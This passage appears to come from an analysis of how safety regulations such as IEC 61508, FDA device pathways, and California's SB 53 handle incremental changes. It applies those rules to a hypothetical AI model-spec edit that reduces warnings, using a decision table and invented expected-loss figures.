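Safety rules outside AI differ in how much a system can change before old evidence stops counting. Salako and colleagues explain that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so even a tiny edit would rule that evidence out. They think one could reasonably object that this is too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability.

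Other rules compare the new system with an existing one. Littlewood and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as it was before the change. They also cite the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A series of small losses could pass such comparisons if each were too small to detect and each new version became the standard for the next.

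In 2019, the FDA proposed approving some changes to medical software that learns from data in advance, under a "predetermined change control plan". As Feng and colleagues describe it, the company lists the modifications it expects to make and the procedure it will use to check them. Once the FDA approves both, the company can release those modifications without further review.

Under this approach, approval depends on whether a change fits the approved list, and a long series of small changes could stay within it. Feng and colleagues note that companies have a reason to make the list as broad as they can. They also note that the proposal did not specify how the checking procedure should work, so it did not require a comparison with a fixed earlier version.

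California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose AI. According to National Law Review, it covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a phrase quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). They do not need the state's approval to release the model.

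The quoted phrase includes no number and no baseline. A developer that compares each version with the previous one could make many small edits and never consider any of them substantial. The same edits might eventually require a new report if the developer compares each version with the one in its last report. China's rule for medical devices is clearer on this point because it measures changes from the last registration.

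SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, according to Mayer Brown (2025). An edit to a model spec is not in itself a change to that framework.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude the harm in the warning example. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If hundreds of users were hurt in separate conversations, no single incident would reach that threshold. A state agency has to review the law's main definitions every year and can recommend updates, so the law's scope may change.

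### The warning edit under each rule

The table applies each rule to the reviewers' two test results. On the broad test, compliance fell by half a point. On the targeted test, the two versions gave different results in 14 scenarios, and in 12 of those only the old wording produced a warning.

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unless harm is shown, broad test | Approve | The drop is not significant |
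| Approve unless harm is shown, targeted test | Reject | A split of 12 to 2 is significant |
| Reject unless safety is shown, 2-point margin | Reject | The interval extends to a 3.2-point drop |
| Choose the higher score, broad test | Reject | The old wording scored half a point higher |
| Choose the lower expected loss | Depends on values | Fewer lectures must be weighed against missing warnings |
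| Review the text | Send back | The new wording can exclude people who don't know the danger |
| Rely on past edits | Approve | Similar edits caused no known harm |
| SB 53 | Probably no new report | Three words are unlikely to count as a substantial modification |

The same rule can give different results on different tests, so a company that chooses a rule without specifying the test leaves much of the decision open. Choosing the wording with the higher score on the broad test gives the right answer here, but mostly by luck, because the new wording would have scored higher in 47 percent of such tests.

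Reviewers who choose by expected loss have to compare an annoyance with a danger. In the invented figures, the change leads to 200 fewer lectures and ten more missing warnings per 10,000 conversations, and one of the ten users who miss a warning is in real danger. The reviewers must decide whether sparing 200 people a lecture justifies leaving one person unaware that their plan could seriously hurt them. Most people would probably say no, and a larger test would not change the comparison much.

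Of these procedures, only the text review is likely to produce a better edit. The editor wanted the model to stop lecturing people who understand a danger, so the clause could require it to point out a serious risk "unless the user has shown that they understand it". The model would then still warn someone who mentions insulin in passing, but not someone who explains how they will watch for low blood sugar. The reviewers can test this wording on the same ambiguous scenarios and on a set in which the user clearly understands the risk.
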